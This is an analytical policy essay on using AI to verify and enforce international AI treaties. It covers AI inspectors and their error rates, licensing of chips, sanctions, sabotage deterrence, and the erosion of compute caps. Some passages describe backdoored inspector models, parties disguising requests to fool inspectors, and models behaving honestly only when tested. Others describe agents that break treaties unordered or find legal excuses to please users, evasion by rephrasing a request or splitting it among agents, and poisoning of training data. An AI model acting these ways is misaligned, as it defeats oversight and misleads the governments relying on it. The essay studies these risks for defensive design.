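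Scher and Thiergart argue that their classifier could miss most of the requests that break the rules and still catch a serious violation, because such a violation takes many requests to a model and finding one would be enough. If a forbidden project produces 1,000 records and an AI inspector has only a 1 per cent chance of recognising each, it will almost certainly flag at least one. But if it also wrongly flags one in 10,000 permitted records, it will flag at least one record in about 10 per cent of honest projects of the same size.

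Requiring five flags before a referral would nearly eliminate these false alarms. The inspector would still refer about 97 per cent of forbidden projects, but fewer than one in ten million honest ones. These figures assume that the inspector's mistakes are independent, which they often won't be. If it misclassifies one of the weather team's records, it may misclassify all of them for the same reason. If a company finds wording that hides the purpose of one request, it can reuse that wording in every request. The real error rates would depend on how many kinds of mistake the model makes, so the parties would have to measure them on whole projects.

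The inspection covers only what enters the machine. A human researcher can work out an idea on a whiteboard and test it on a private cluster without leaving any trace in the company's records. Automated research is easier to check in this respect because AI agents leave a transcript whenever they work on monitored chips.

### Two early tests

Shumailov and colleagues report one small test. They generated 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 points, gave each point one of three colours, and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight model from 2024, to check that no two connected points had the same colour. When the model approved a colouring, it was right 83 per cent of the time, but it approved only 14 per cent of the correct ones. If a correct colouring stood for compliance, the model would have refused to clear 86 per cent of honest parties.

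That is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026, and colouring is an exact problem that suits ordinary software. Shumailov and colleagues noticed that the model was better at writing a program to check the colours than at checking them itself. An AI treaty inspector could likewise use ordinary code to add up chip hours and compare dates, and use its own judgement only for questions that code can't answer.

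Duddu and He tested whether a model can answer questions about a document without revealing the parts its owner wants to protect. They ran three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters inside a protected processor and an H100 in its confidential mode. In the simplest task, the models read public encyclopaedia passages. Without extra protection, hostile questions made two of the models reveal protected words every time and the third 57 per cent of the time. Training the models to resist such questions cut the rate to between 11 and 18 per cent. Adding a second model, which checked each answer and rewrote those that leaked, lowered the rate to about 1 per cent.

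The protection hardly affected accuracy in this task. The best model's score fell from 0.81 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer. In another task, finding what several parties' private lists had in common, the same model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The models answered a question about a passage in two or three seconds, the check added about nine seconds, and a rewrite took another 29.

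The experiment also counted leaks through paraphrase and hints, which remained in up to 5 per cent of answers, depending on the model and the type of question. Even at 3 per cent, a rival who asked 100 independent questions would have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one leak. The true rate may be higher, because the model that checked answers for leaks was of the same type as the one that had filtered them, and would probably miss the same hints. These leaks are a good reason for a treaty to allow only fixed verdicts and no written explanations.

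Neither test put two adversaries against each other. In Duddu and He's experiment, the attackers tried to extract secrets, but nobody tried to obtain a false verdict by forging documents or training a hidden bias into the model. The protected words were also known in advance. The tests therefore give no error rates for an inspector reading the records of a laboratory that is trying to deceive it. The design leaves out attacks that read secrets from a chip's timing or power use. It also relies on Intel and Nvidia to sign honestly for the hardware they make, so a Chinese laboratory would have to trust two American companies with its research.

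Forethought suggests starting with cheaper projects. Researchers could run consistency checks on old cases whose internal documents later became public, such as Enron, to see whether a model finds the known wrongdoing. Lawyers might use a confidential auditor to check whether the documents a company withheld from a court were privileged. For a treaty, each government could prepare a set of fictional projects, including some carefully disguised violations, and see how many of the violations the other government's preferred model caught.

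### Whose model is it?

Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept a verdict from a model that the other trained. Even an open model may contain a backdoor, meaning that its developer trained it to behave normally until it receives a particular password. Scher and Thiergart raise this problem for models that countries promise to train to respect treaties. It would be worse in an inspector, because limiting the output to a verdict does not stop the model from hiding a violation with a single false "no breach found". Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the password, so they would probably miss the backdoor.

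The parties could use two models, one chosen by each side, but the benefit depends on how they combine the results. If they act only when both models flag a project, a country can protect itself by corrupting the model it chose. Reviewing a project when either model flags it is safer for the inspecting side, because a corrupt model can cause unnecessary reviews but can't clear a violation by itself. This rule doesn't help if both models have the same blind spot, which is plausible when developers train on much of the same text and learn from each other's systems. The parties could also restrict the choice to models released before negotiations began, when there was less reason to plant a bias in favour of one side.

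Reviewing whatever either model flags will produce more false alarms. At the 1 per cent weekly false-alarm rate used earlier, adding a second independent model would raise an honest site's chance of at least one needless review in a year from about 41 to about 65 per cent. If every referral became an international incident, governments would soon stop believing the inspector even when it was right.

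Forethought proposes giving a falsely accused institution a right of rebuttal, which would let it supply more data to the system before anyone publishes the finding. A treaty could likewise keep referrals private until people had reviewed them. Forethought also imagines that sufficiently robust systems might enforce some treaty provisions themselves, but a mistaken verdict does far less damage if it can only start a review.

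### Misleading the inspector

The inspected party has large advantages over an AI inspector. It may know the inspector model's weights, it prepares the material the model reads, and it never has to reveal how many ways of disguising that material it tried. Forethought accepts that checking the claims of an institution that manipulates its own data is substantially harder than helping an honest one, and that confidential monitoring has to meet this higher standard.

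Most of the useful defences are outside the model. The hashes stop the operator from altering its records once it learns which project the inspectors have picked. An AI inspector that saw only the operator's own account would be little better than a declaration by the operator. But if the taps, chip logs and interviews come from sources the operator doesn't control, a forged record has to agree with all of them. Models are good at finding contradictions in large bodies of text, so more independent evidence should make the inspector harder to fool.

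### Can AI police AI?

Governments may agree to stabilise AI because they fear that advanced systems will pursue goals of their own. Using such a system as the inspector seems odd, since it might favour systems like itself or share their errors. The sealed machine helps, because a model that keeps no memory and can give only three answers can do little beyond giving a false verdict on a project.

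States could also use an older, weaker model that people understand better. Reading a record of an experiment is usually easier than designing the experiment, so the inspector doesn't usually need to be as capable as whoever designed it. But if the model falls too far behind, it won't understand the research it is reading. Scher and Thiergart worry that a model capable enough for some inspection work may not be trustworthy, and they think the mechanisms in their report are unlikely to withstand superintelligent AI in any case.

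Planted violations would give the parties some evidence that the model is honest. If it secretly passed one violation in ten, 30 planted cases would have about a 96 per cent chance of catching it at least once. The test works only if the model can't distinguish planted cases from real ones. Forethought wants developers to build systems that can tell a real environment from a counterfeit, so that a cheating party can't show the inspector a fake laboratory. A model with that skill might also recognise the planted cases and behave honestly only when it was being tested.

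## What AI could add to the response to a violation

After inspectors find a violation, governments still have to penalize it. AI can help them work out who was responsible, assemble the evidence and trace payments, but it can't make a government willing to quarrel with a major trading partner.

Responses range from a private warning to an attack on the offending project, and the harsher ones need better evidence. Let B be the benefit of responding to a real violation, H the harm of responding to an innocent party, and q the chance that the accusation is true. Responding is worthwhile when

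q > H / (H + B).

Suppose that B is 9 and H is 1 for a warning, 30 and 20 for cutting off a country's access to chips, and 50 and 450 for sabotage. Then governments should be at least 10 per cent sure before sending a warning, 40 per cent sure before cutting off chips and 90 per cent sure before sabotaging anything. In the earlier example of a scan of 10,000 sites, a single flag was right less than 5 per cent of the time, which wouldn't justify even a warning. A flag that passed a second independent check was right about 82 per cent of the time, which would justify cutting off chips but not sabotage.

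### Warnings and evidence files

In a warning, others tell a government what they have found and ask it to explain. If satellite images show a large undeclared data centre, an AI system could gather the records about it into one file, link every claim to its source and look for innocent explanations, such as a bitcoin mine. This might take analysts weeks but software perhaps only hours, which matters if the site could finish a forbidden run in the meantime.

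A thorough file of evidence can still be wrong. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council satellite images and played intercepted conversations as evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. An AI system could also write a persuasive file from bad evidence. AI makes documents easier to forge too, so the accused government and third parties will want to examine the original records.

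How hard it is to attribute a violation depends on the rule. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that if a state stops delivering benefits it promised to share, the recipients will soon notice. But if a treaty forbids cyberattacks by AI agents on certain infrastructure, an attack on that infrastructure doesn't prove that an agent was involved, let alone whose it was. Violations of a ban on automated AI research inside a state's own networks might take much longer to discover.

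A legal rule could simplify attribution more than any software could. The article suggests that a treaty could hold each state responsible for violations by any AI agent operating from its territory. Accusers would then have to show where the agent ran, but not who gave it orders. They also wouldn't have to prove that the state meant to break the rule, because the general law of state responsibility doesn't require intent.

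### Challenge inspections

If the explanation doesn't satisfy the other parties, they can ask to see the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Openly accusing another state is politically risky, and better evidence from AI might make governments more willing to do it.

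Under that convention, a state can keep inspectors out of the buildings for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. In that time, a hidden site with 100,000 H100s could complete nearly 40 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, or its operator could copy a finished model elsewhere and wipe the disks. Removing the chips unseen would be much harder. AI could help during the wait by checking new satellite images for trucks, and afterwards by reading whatever records the operator produced. But the visit would probably provide better evidence that the site existed than of what it had computed.

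### Cutting off chips and cloud services

A violator that rents its chips from a cloud company can lose access to them in minutes, because the company only has to close the account. The violator may then open a new account under another name. Software can look for returning customers by comparing payment details, network addresses and patterns of use, although a mistaken match might shut down a hospital's systems.

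A state that owns its chips is harder to cut off, unless the chips need permission to keep working. In one kind of licensing scheme, a regulator signs a licence, a short file that names one chip and allows it a certain number of operations. Software built into the chip checks the signature, counts down the operations, and stops the chip when the allowance runs out. A count is safer than an expiry date because an owner might set back the chip's clock. Someone can carry the file in on a memory stick, so the data centre doesn't have to be online. The regulator can punish a violation by refusing to issue new licences.

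The scheme uses almost no AI. It relies on cryptography, a tamper-resistant counter and a secure place to store keys, though AI might help the regulator spot suspicious renewal requests.

The length of the licence determines how much damage a violator can still do. A site with 100,000 H100s and a fresh allowance worth 30 days of work could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations before the chips stopped, 260 times MIRI's ban threshold. Each licence would have to cover less than three hours' work to keep the site below the threshold. With licences that short, a fault at the licensing office could shut down every busy data centre in the scheme within three hours. Monthly licences are still useful against longer runs. A run a thousand times the threshold would take this site almost four months and need three renewals, any of which the regulator could refuse.

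Governments would also have to agree on who signs the licences. If each licence needs signatures from both Washington and Beijing, either can switch off the other's data centres. If one signature is enough, each will license its own. They could require two signatures out of three, with a neutral body holding the third key, but that body would decide every dispute between them. Anyone who stole enough keys could license forbidden work, and anyone who could block renewals could cause an enormous outage. The scheme would also miss most of the chips already in use unless manufacturers could add licensing through a software update, which an owner with physical access could try to undo.

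### Trade and financial sanctions

Sanctions can put pressure on a state that already has all the chips it needs, by restricting its other trade or its access to banks. Evaders usually respond by trading through new companies or third countries. After Western governments restricted exports to Russia in 2022, their exports to Kyrgyzstan and Armenia rose sharply, which suggested that some goods were being sent on to Russia. Spotting that rise in the trade figures didn't require AI. AI is more useful for identifying the companies involved, because the same director may appear under several spellings in several alphabets.

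American financial sanctions also cover any company in which sanctioned parties directly or indirectly own a total of at least 50 per cent. If a sanctioned firm owns 60 per cent of company A, and A owns half of company B, the sanctions cover both. Ordinary software can follow this chain once it has the ownership figures. A language model can extract those figures from thousands of company filings, but it can't discover a secret agreement under which a friend holds shares on a sanctioned party's behalf.

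Faster tracing may just make evaders set up companies more often, as in Jin and colleagues' model of persistent redesign. Sanctions are also slow. If they take a year to hurt, they can't stop a four-month training run, though the prospect of them may deter it. Sanctions also harm the countries that impose them, and with sanctions against China that harm would be very large however well AI traced the evasion.

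### Threatening sabotage

The most severe response is to interfere with the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state would expect its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, for example through cyberattacks, and so ideally would never make one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that the threat alone could be enough to deter states, but that a stable regime needs clear escalation protocols, data centres built away from cities, and transparency about AI infrastructure.

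Sabotage can deter where ordinary penalties fail, because it takes away the prize. If it stops the project with probability s, an attempt to win a prize worth G is worth only (1 − s)G. Suppose G is 95, the value at which punishment had to be almost certain, and the project costs 10. The attempt stops being worthwhile once s exceeds about 0.9, even without a further penalty.

Sabotage is unlikely to succeed nine times in ten. Developers can store copies of a partly trained model in several places and resume training from the latest one. If an attack halts a four-month run for three weeks, the run still finishes in less than five months. Stuxnet, the computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Repeated attacks might do more, although defenders would learn from each one what to fix.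 AI could help attackers find weaknesses and defenders repair them, and nobody knows which side would gain more.

It's also unclear what would trigger an attack. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but no comparable event marks when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. A treaty could set a clear threshold, but a threat to attack anyone who crossed it may not be believable. MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is precise, yet few leaders would expect a rival to risk war over a training run slightly above it. They might well believe a threat to attack when superintelligence is close, but neither side could tell when that was.

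MAIM also risks escalation. A LessWrong post that borrows the title *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that MAIM sounds like a "Hot War", since the methods Hendrycks and colleagues list include blackmail, attacks on nearby power plants, physical strikes and threats to assets unrelated to AI. Attacking a power plant could cut off electricity to other customers, and the target may mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one. A state that expects sabotage also has a good reason to hide its data centres, which would reduce the transparency MAIM depends on.

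Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They conclude that governments will consider sabotage anyway, so it's better to make the threat stable. This is a reasonable reply to critics who say MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that sabotage would work, since states may be strongly tempted to attack and still achieve little.

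### Agents that refuse

States could also try to prevent some violations by deploying AI agents that won't commit them. A treaty-following agent would obey its government's instructions except where they required it to break a designated treaty. This idea grew out of research on law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss more broadly in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

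One argument for such agents is that ordinary ones may make violations easier. A human official asked to break a treaty may refuse, leak the order or worry about prosecution. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that an agent loyal only to its government would have much less reason to do any of these things, and cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat more often than people did. An agent might even break the treaty without orders if it judged that this would benefit its government, and other states couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered the violation. An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 3*, warned that lawless agents would make it harder for states to commit credibly to how they would behave after artificial general intelligence arrives.

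Suppose a ministry asks an AI agent to run experiments on a new training method, and a treaty bans automated research that makes training more efficient. Before starting, the agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply. It would work out what they could mean, consult past rulings if the text was unclear, and estimate how likely the experiments were to breach them. If the risk was above a level the parties had agreed on, it would refuse and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative. To save computation, it might do a full analysis only in doubtful cases.

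The agent could interpret the treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose rules most governments accept as customary law. It would start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It would also consider later agreements between the parties and how they have applied the treaty. If the meaning were still obscure, it could consult the negotiating records. States can also define terms themselves, which would help with a phrase like "automated AI research" that has no settled legal meaning.

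These rules often allow more than one reading, and each government would probably want its own agent to choose the reading that favoured it. The article therefore suggests a special tribunal whose interpretations would be final. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, and agents could apply its rulings to similar cases. But member states might leave the treaty if the tribunal's interpretations moved too far from what those states intended.

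AI systems are already fairly good at legal argument. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in the 2025 Jessup competition, a prestigious international law contest. The submissions received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, though judges found the substantive analysis weak. In another test, models correctly described how to establish a rule of customary law but then didn't follow that method. So an agent's written reasoning may not show how it reached its conclusion. An agent trained to please its users might also find a legal excuse for whatever they asked.

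Other people could mislead the agent too. A network of pro-Russian websites has published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence what language models learn. Tests found that leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least a third of the time. A state could use the same method to spread a false history of how governments had applied the treaty. The agent could avoid much of this by relying only on authenticated records.

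A government determined to cheat could retrain the agent's model, change its hidden instructions or switch to an unrestricted model in a secret data centre. To detect this, inspectors could compare the weights running in declared data centres with those of an approved version. The parties could also require agents to connect to a certified server that checked a random sample of their legal judgements. If inspectors found an altered agent, the parties could treat the alteration itself as a violation and respond as they would to any other. They would have to certify each new version of the model and would still need other ways to find secret data centres.

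A government could also get around an unaltered agent by rephrasing a forbidden request. If the agent wrongly accepted one version in 10,000, and its mistakes were independent, 10,000 attempts would give the government a 63 per cent chance of success. Or the government could divide the work among many agents, each of which might judge its own part lawful even though the whole was not. According to the article, current agents are too unreliable for direct use. More reliable agents would be most useful for stopping accidental or deniable violations by a government that meant to comply.

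### AI with standing authority to enforce

A stronger proposal would let AI systems impose penalties themselves. Member states would agree on the rules, give the systems control over something members need, such as chip licences, and instruct the systems to penalise any member that broke the rules.

In the earlier example, governments punished only half of the violations that inspectors detected, so the chance of punishment was 30 per cent, just too low to deter cheating. A system that punished every detected violation would raise that chance to 60 per cent, even if inspectors detected no more violations than before.

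AI could also carry out commitments that later governments might abandon. If each new government had a 10 per cent chance of abandoning an agreement, there would be about a 65 per cent chance of the agreement ending within ten changes of government. A country that expects an agreement to end this way has less reason to give up its own AI programme now.

*AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals far longer than people can, perhaps for millions or even trillions of years. Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors understand the rules differently. An AI system can be copied exactly, so an institution could keep copies in many places, compare them regularly and replace any that had changed. When a new question arose, it could ask an unaltered copy what the founders' rules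 implied. If each of three copies had a 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks, and their faults were independent, the chance of finding a majority corrupted at any one check would be about 0.03 per cent.

The argument assumes that developers can build systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given, and that no outside power can overthrow the institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the second assumption could hold if most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and gave it the means to defend itself.

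This claim about what would be technically possible is speculative. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called his own earlier discussion of such lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it was backed by some informal notes by Riedel rather than an in-depth technical report. The 2022 paper is more thorough, but nobody can test a prediction about institutions that last for millions of years.

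The same methods would also preserve mistakes. Comparing copies exposes a copy that has changed, but not an error that was in all of them from the start. If the original system wrongly treated some kinds of weather research as forbidden AI research, every copy would make the same error. Automatic penalties would also skip the investigation that keeps false alarms from harming honest states. Two automatic systems might respond to each other's penalties faster than people could intervene.

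An enforcer able to coerce the United States and China would need to be more powerful than either. Whoever controlled it, through a hidden instruction or a stolen key, could gain decisive dominance over both, which many supporters of a stabilisation regime want to prevent. If nobody controlled it, the parties would depend entirely on it having the right goals. A weaker enforcer would be safer, but a great power could defy it.

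Rules also go out of date. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow much more capable systems after several years of better algorithms, and might become needlessly strict if researchers found a safe way to build them. Detailed treaties may go out of date especially easily. The Chemical Weapons Convention runs to more than 200 pages, and its members had to go through a formal amendment process to cover novichok nerve agents. The 1925 Geneva Protocol has about 350 words, and states adapted it to several technological changes over five decades by interpreting it broadly. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents would make much longer and more detailed treaties practical, which could reduce loopholes now but require more amendments later. The tribunal it proposes would help, because the tribunal's judgements could change over time.

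Any power to change the rules weakens the commitment somewhat, since a government may hope to change them in its own favour. But the commitment only needs to last through a dangerous few decades. States could let an AI system take only steps that people can quickly reverse, such as withholding new chip licences for three days while governments examine the evidence. Sanctions and sabotage would still need a human decision. The system's authority could also expire every ten years unless the parties renewed it. States might then prepare to cheat as the date approached, so they would do better to negotiate each renewal several years early.

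## Whether enforcement can keep up as AI gets cheaper

Controls on AI can weaken even if nobody breaks or amends them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models how this happens. In the model, an actor such as a government or a company wants an AI capability if its value to that actor exceeds the cost of acquiring it. Once a developer has shown that a capability is possible, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Eventually more actors want the capability than the regime will tolerate, and it has to hold back a growing number of them.

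Sytsma concludes that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Judging by the steps of the model, the first is probably that the cost of a capability keeps falling until demand exceeds the access the regime will tolerate. The second is probably that the cost of enforcement rises with the number of actors to hold back, and the third that the regime's money, staff and political support don't grow as fast. If so, governments can influence the second and third by choosing cheaper methods and paying for more enforcement, but they have much less control over the first. Export controls and rules on cloud access raise the cost of a capability, but they mainly affect actors who were undecided, and Sytsma expects them to delay the technology's spread rather than contain it permanently.

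An invented example shows how long different measures could delay the point at which enforcement becomes unaffordable. Suppose a capability costs $900 million to reproduce, ten actors think it worth the price, and their number triples whenever the price falls by two-thirds. The regime tolerates five of them and spends $2 million a year watching each of the others, from an annual budget of $200 million. If the price falls by two-thirds every year, the regime has to watch 25 actors after one year, 85 after two and 265 after three, so it runs out of money early in the third year. An export control that doubled the price would postpone this by about seven and a half months. Cutting the cost of watching each actor by nine-tenths would postpone it by about two years, but the money would still run out because the number of actors keeps tripling.

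Raising the cost of access can also backfire, a possibility that RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) examines. For example, if licensing made monitored cloud services more expensive than a small private cluster, some customers would probably buy their own chips, which would be harder for inspectors to monitor.

### How quickly a compute cap erodes

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better algorithms divide that number by f each year. After t years it takes 10²⁶ / fᵗ. If f is 3, the capability takes about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations after three years. If f is 6, it takes about 4.6 × 10²³, which is below MIRI's ban threshold of 10²⁴.

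At 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s could train the capability today in about 12 days. If the computation required falls sixfold each year (f = 6), a shipping container with 100 H100s could do it in less than eight weeks after three years. If it falls threefold each year (f = 3), the container would need 14 months, but a site with 1,000 H100s would need six weeks.

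Researchers disagree widely about f. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates, including one based on 231 language models and one based on the falling price of running open models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives higher estimates. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying each central estimate to the 10²⁶ example.

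| Basis of the estimate | Central f | Range | Needed after three years | Time until below 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 years |
| Prices of running open models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 1–50 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best algorithms | 9 | 3–40 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 2.1 years |

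The price-based estimate concerns inference, so it is only an indirect guide to training. Other summaries differ just as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3 to 60.

The method that Ho and colleagues used shows why the range is so wide. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, C, and assumed that

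C = k log F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Their average values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a factor of about 6. But k is inside an exponential, and they had enough data to estimate it for only three families of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 gave a k of 0.20 and a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 gave a k of 0.12 and a factor of 20. They distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

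These estimates leave out distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a more capable model. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to deter distillation. A violator who can use a permitted model might therefore match it with even less compute than the estimates imply, though distillation probably wouldn't let the violator far surpass it.

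### Small runs may gain less

A hidden project would probably be smaller than the largest public ones, and algorithms may have improved less at small scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency at the scale of 2023's large models improved about 3,360-fold over a decade, or 2.3-fold a year. An earlier estimate was 22,000-fold. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the improvement could be only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year, which is less than chips improved over the same period. That scale is extremely small, since one H100 does 10¹⁶ operations in about ten seconds. A dangerous training run in a container would fall between the two scales.

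The same work attributes 72 per cent of the gains at 2023 scale, measured in logarithms, to one design change, the switch from older networks to the transformer that underlies today's language models. So the compute needed might fall slowly for several years and then drop suddenly. A treaty that lowered its cap on a smooth schedule would be too strict before the drop and too loose after it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers who also have more compute. If compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stagnate. But researchers who couldn't use larger runs might develop methods suited to small ones, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A cap on compute could therefore slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective, or direct research towards the small runs that inspectors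 find hardest to detect.

AI would keep getting cheaper even if spending on hardware were frozen. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the growth in effective compute to yearly increases of 1.5-fold in compute per dollar, 2.5-fold in investment and about 3-fold in algorithmic efficiency. Without the growth in investment, the cost of a given capability would still fall about 4.5-fold each year. Scher and Thiergart use a lower figure of 1.3 for compute per dollar, which would make the yearly fall 3.9-fold.

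They also warn that AI may automate algorithmic research relatively early because it is intellectual work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an unrestricted takeoff in which the most advanced AI does research ten times as fast as an automated programmer with the same compute. If training efficiency also improved ten times as fast, a cap that would otherwise last four years would last about five months.

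In that model, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for research, so halving the pace means cutting research compute by three-quarters. Total compute doubles every six months, so a regime would have to halve research's share of it every six months to keep research compute constant. After three years, that share would be one sixty-fourth of its original size. Even then, progress would speed up as the models doing the research improved.

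### Lowering the cap

*The Closing Window* concludes that governments will have to lower the threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. But they may lower it at the wrong speed. If the compute needed to train such models falls by a factor of 6 each year and the treaty divides the threshold by only 3, the threshold will be eight times too high after three years. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 and the treaty divides the threshold by 6, it will be eight times too low, and the treaty will prohibit harmless work.

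The starting threshold also matters. Four of the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares set a ban threshold, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The difference between the lowest and highest equals about six years of algorithmic progress at f = 3, or four years at f = 6.

Governments could use benchmark scores to decide when to review the cap. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. On average, it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations where there was none. The method is therefore good enough to prompt a review, but not to lower a cap automatically. Secret models also wouldn't appear in the published scores.

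*The Closing Window* predicts that compute controls would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Suppose such a chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 3 × 10²¹, a year's work for one chip, after about nine and a half years at f = 3, or six years at f = 6. The model might still not fit in the chip's memory.

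### Which monitoring stays affordable

Some kinds of enforcement would stop working long before that. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that searching for hidden sites will become intractable first. Monitoring registered chips would work for longer, because inspectors already know where each chip is and watch it individually. Tracking new chips would also work for longer. A factory that can make frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret, but a secret factory becomes more plausible as the chips needed for a violation get simpler.

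The number of places to search also grows quickly as smaller sites are included. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses draw about as much power as a container of 100 H100s.

Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Software seems well suited to this, because a program that can analyse one electricity record can analyse a million at little extra cost, but people still have to investigate what it flags. If an investigation costs $50,000 and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of sites, scanning a million sites would lead to 10,000 needless investigations, costing $500 million. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01 per cent, they would cost $5 million. For a growing regime, an AI tool that makes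 fewer mistakes is therefore more valuable than one that only scans faster. A small improvement may just produce more cases, as in Jin and colleagues' model.

Automatic checks on registered chips avoid part of this problem, since a failed location check or licence renewal points to a particular machine. AI could help work out which failures are ordinary faults, so inspectors have fewer sites to visit.

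Sytsma also recommends using the time gained from controls to protect the scarce inputs needed to do harm with an AI capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from making a pathogen even if the knowledge of how to do so were widely available. This is good advice for dangers that depend on a physical ingredient. It offers much less protection against the superintelligence that MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent, because such a system might find a way to cause harm that nobody had thought to guard against.

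### When cheaters use AI too

Better image analysis mostly helps inspectors, at least with large sites, and they can also run improved software on old images. But a builder can buy the same images and test a disguise on similar software before construction starts. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* summarises a RAND study of the contest between hiding and finding in war. The researchers expect AI to help militaries find targets by combining data from many sensors, but also to help the other side organise elaborate deception. Small data centres already look ordinary, so they may not need a disguise.

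Forgery gives cheaters a clearer advantage. AI can produce invoices, permits and company histories that agree with one another. It can also create what RUSI's *Algorithms of Evasion* (2026), a British report on evading sanctions, calls synthetic identities, which mix real and invented personal details. Suppose a hidden site needs ten forged records, and inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of rejecting each one, independently of the others. All ten pass only 35 per cent of the time. If AI cuts the chance of rejection to 1 per cent, all ten pass 90 per cent of the time. Inspectors could use better forgery detectors, but digital signatures from foreign customs offices and banks would probably work better. AI can't forge a properly protected signature just by making the document more convincing, although a corrupt official can still sign a false document.

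Distributed training also helps cheaters, and it helps them more as compute requirements fall, because they need fewer sites and accomplices. AI might help inspectors recognise the traffic between sites, but training methods that need less communication produce less traffic to detect.

Chip design could help either inspectors or violators. Manufacturers can build location checks and licences into new chips, or make chips that run only an approved model. But more efficient chips let a violator do the same work with less electricity and floor space, and consumer chips might escape the registry. Inspectors benefit from better chips only if governments agree on the security features before factories produce large numbers of chips without them.

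Inspectors may also be slower than cheaters to adopt new tools. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) compares technologies that help states acquire nuclear weapons with technologies that help others detect the attempt. It simulates cases in which AI rapidly improves the means of acquiring weapons while detection improves in steps, and finds that uncertainty about hidden programmes could widen. The simulations are a way to structure the problem, not a forecast, but AI treaties could face the same difficulty. A cheater can install new software overnight, whereas inspectors may need every party's consent to use a new tool. If concealment improved by 50 per cent a year and inspectors caught up only every four years, they would lag by a factor of about five just before each upgrade.

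### Would a halt freeze the inspectors as well?

A successful halt would stop public AI systems from becoming more capable, including the ones inspectors use, but a secret project could continue. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone, with training compute held constant, raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 differ by about 0.55 units. A violator with frontier-scale compute who secretly kept up the estimated rate would gain a lead of that size over the inspectors' AI in about two years, though it could take anywhere from one year to more than five.

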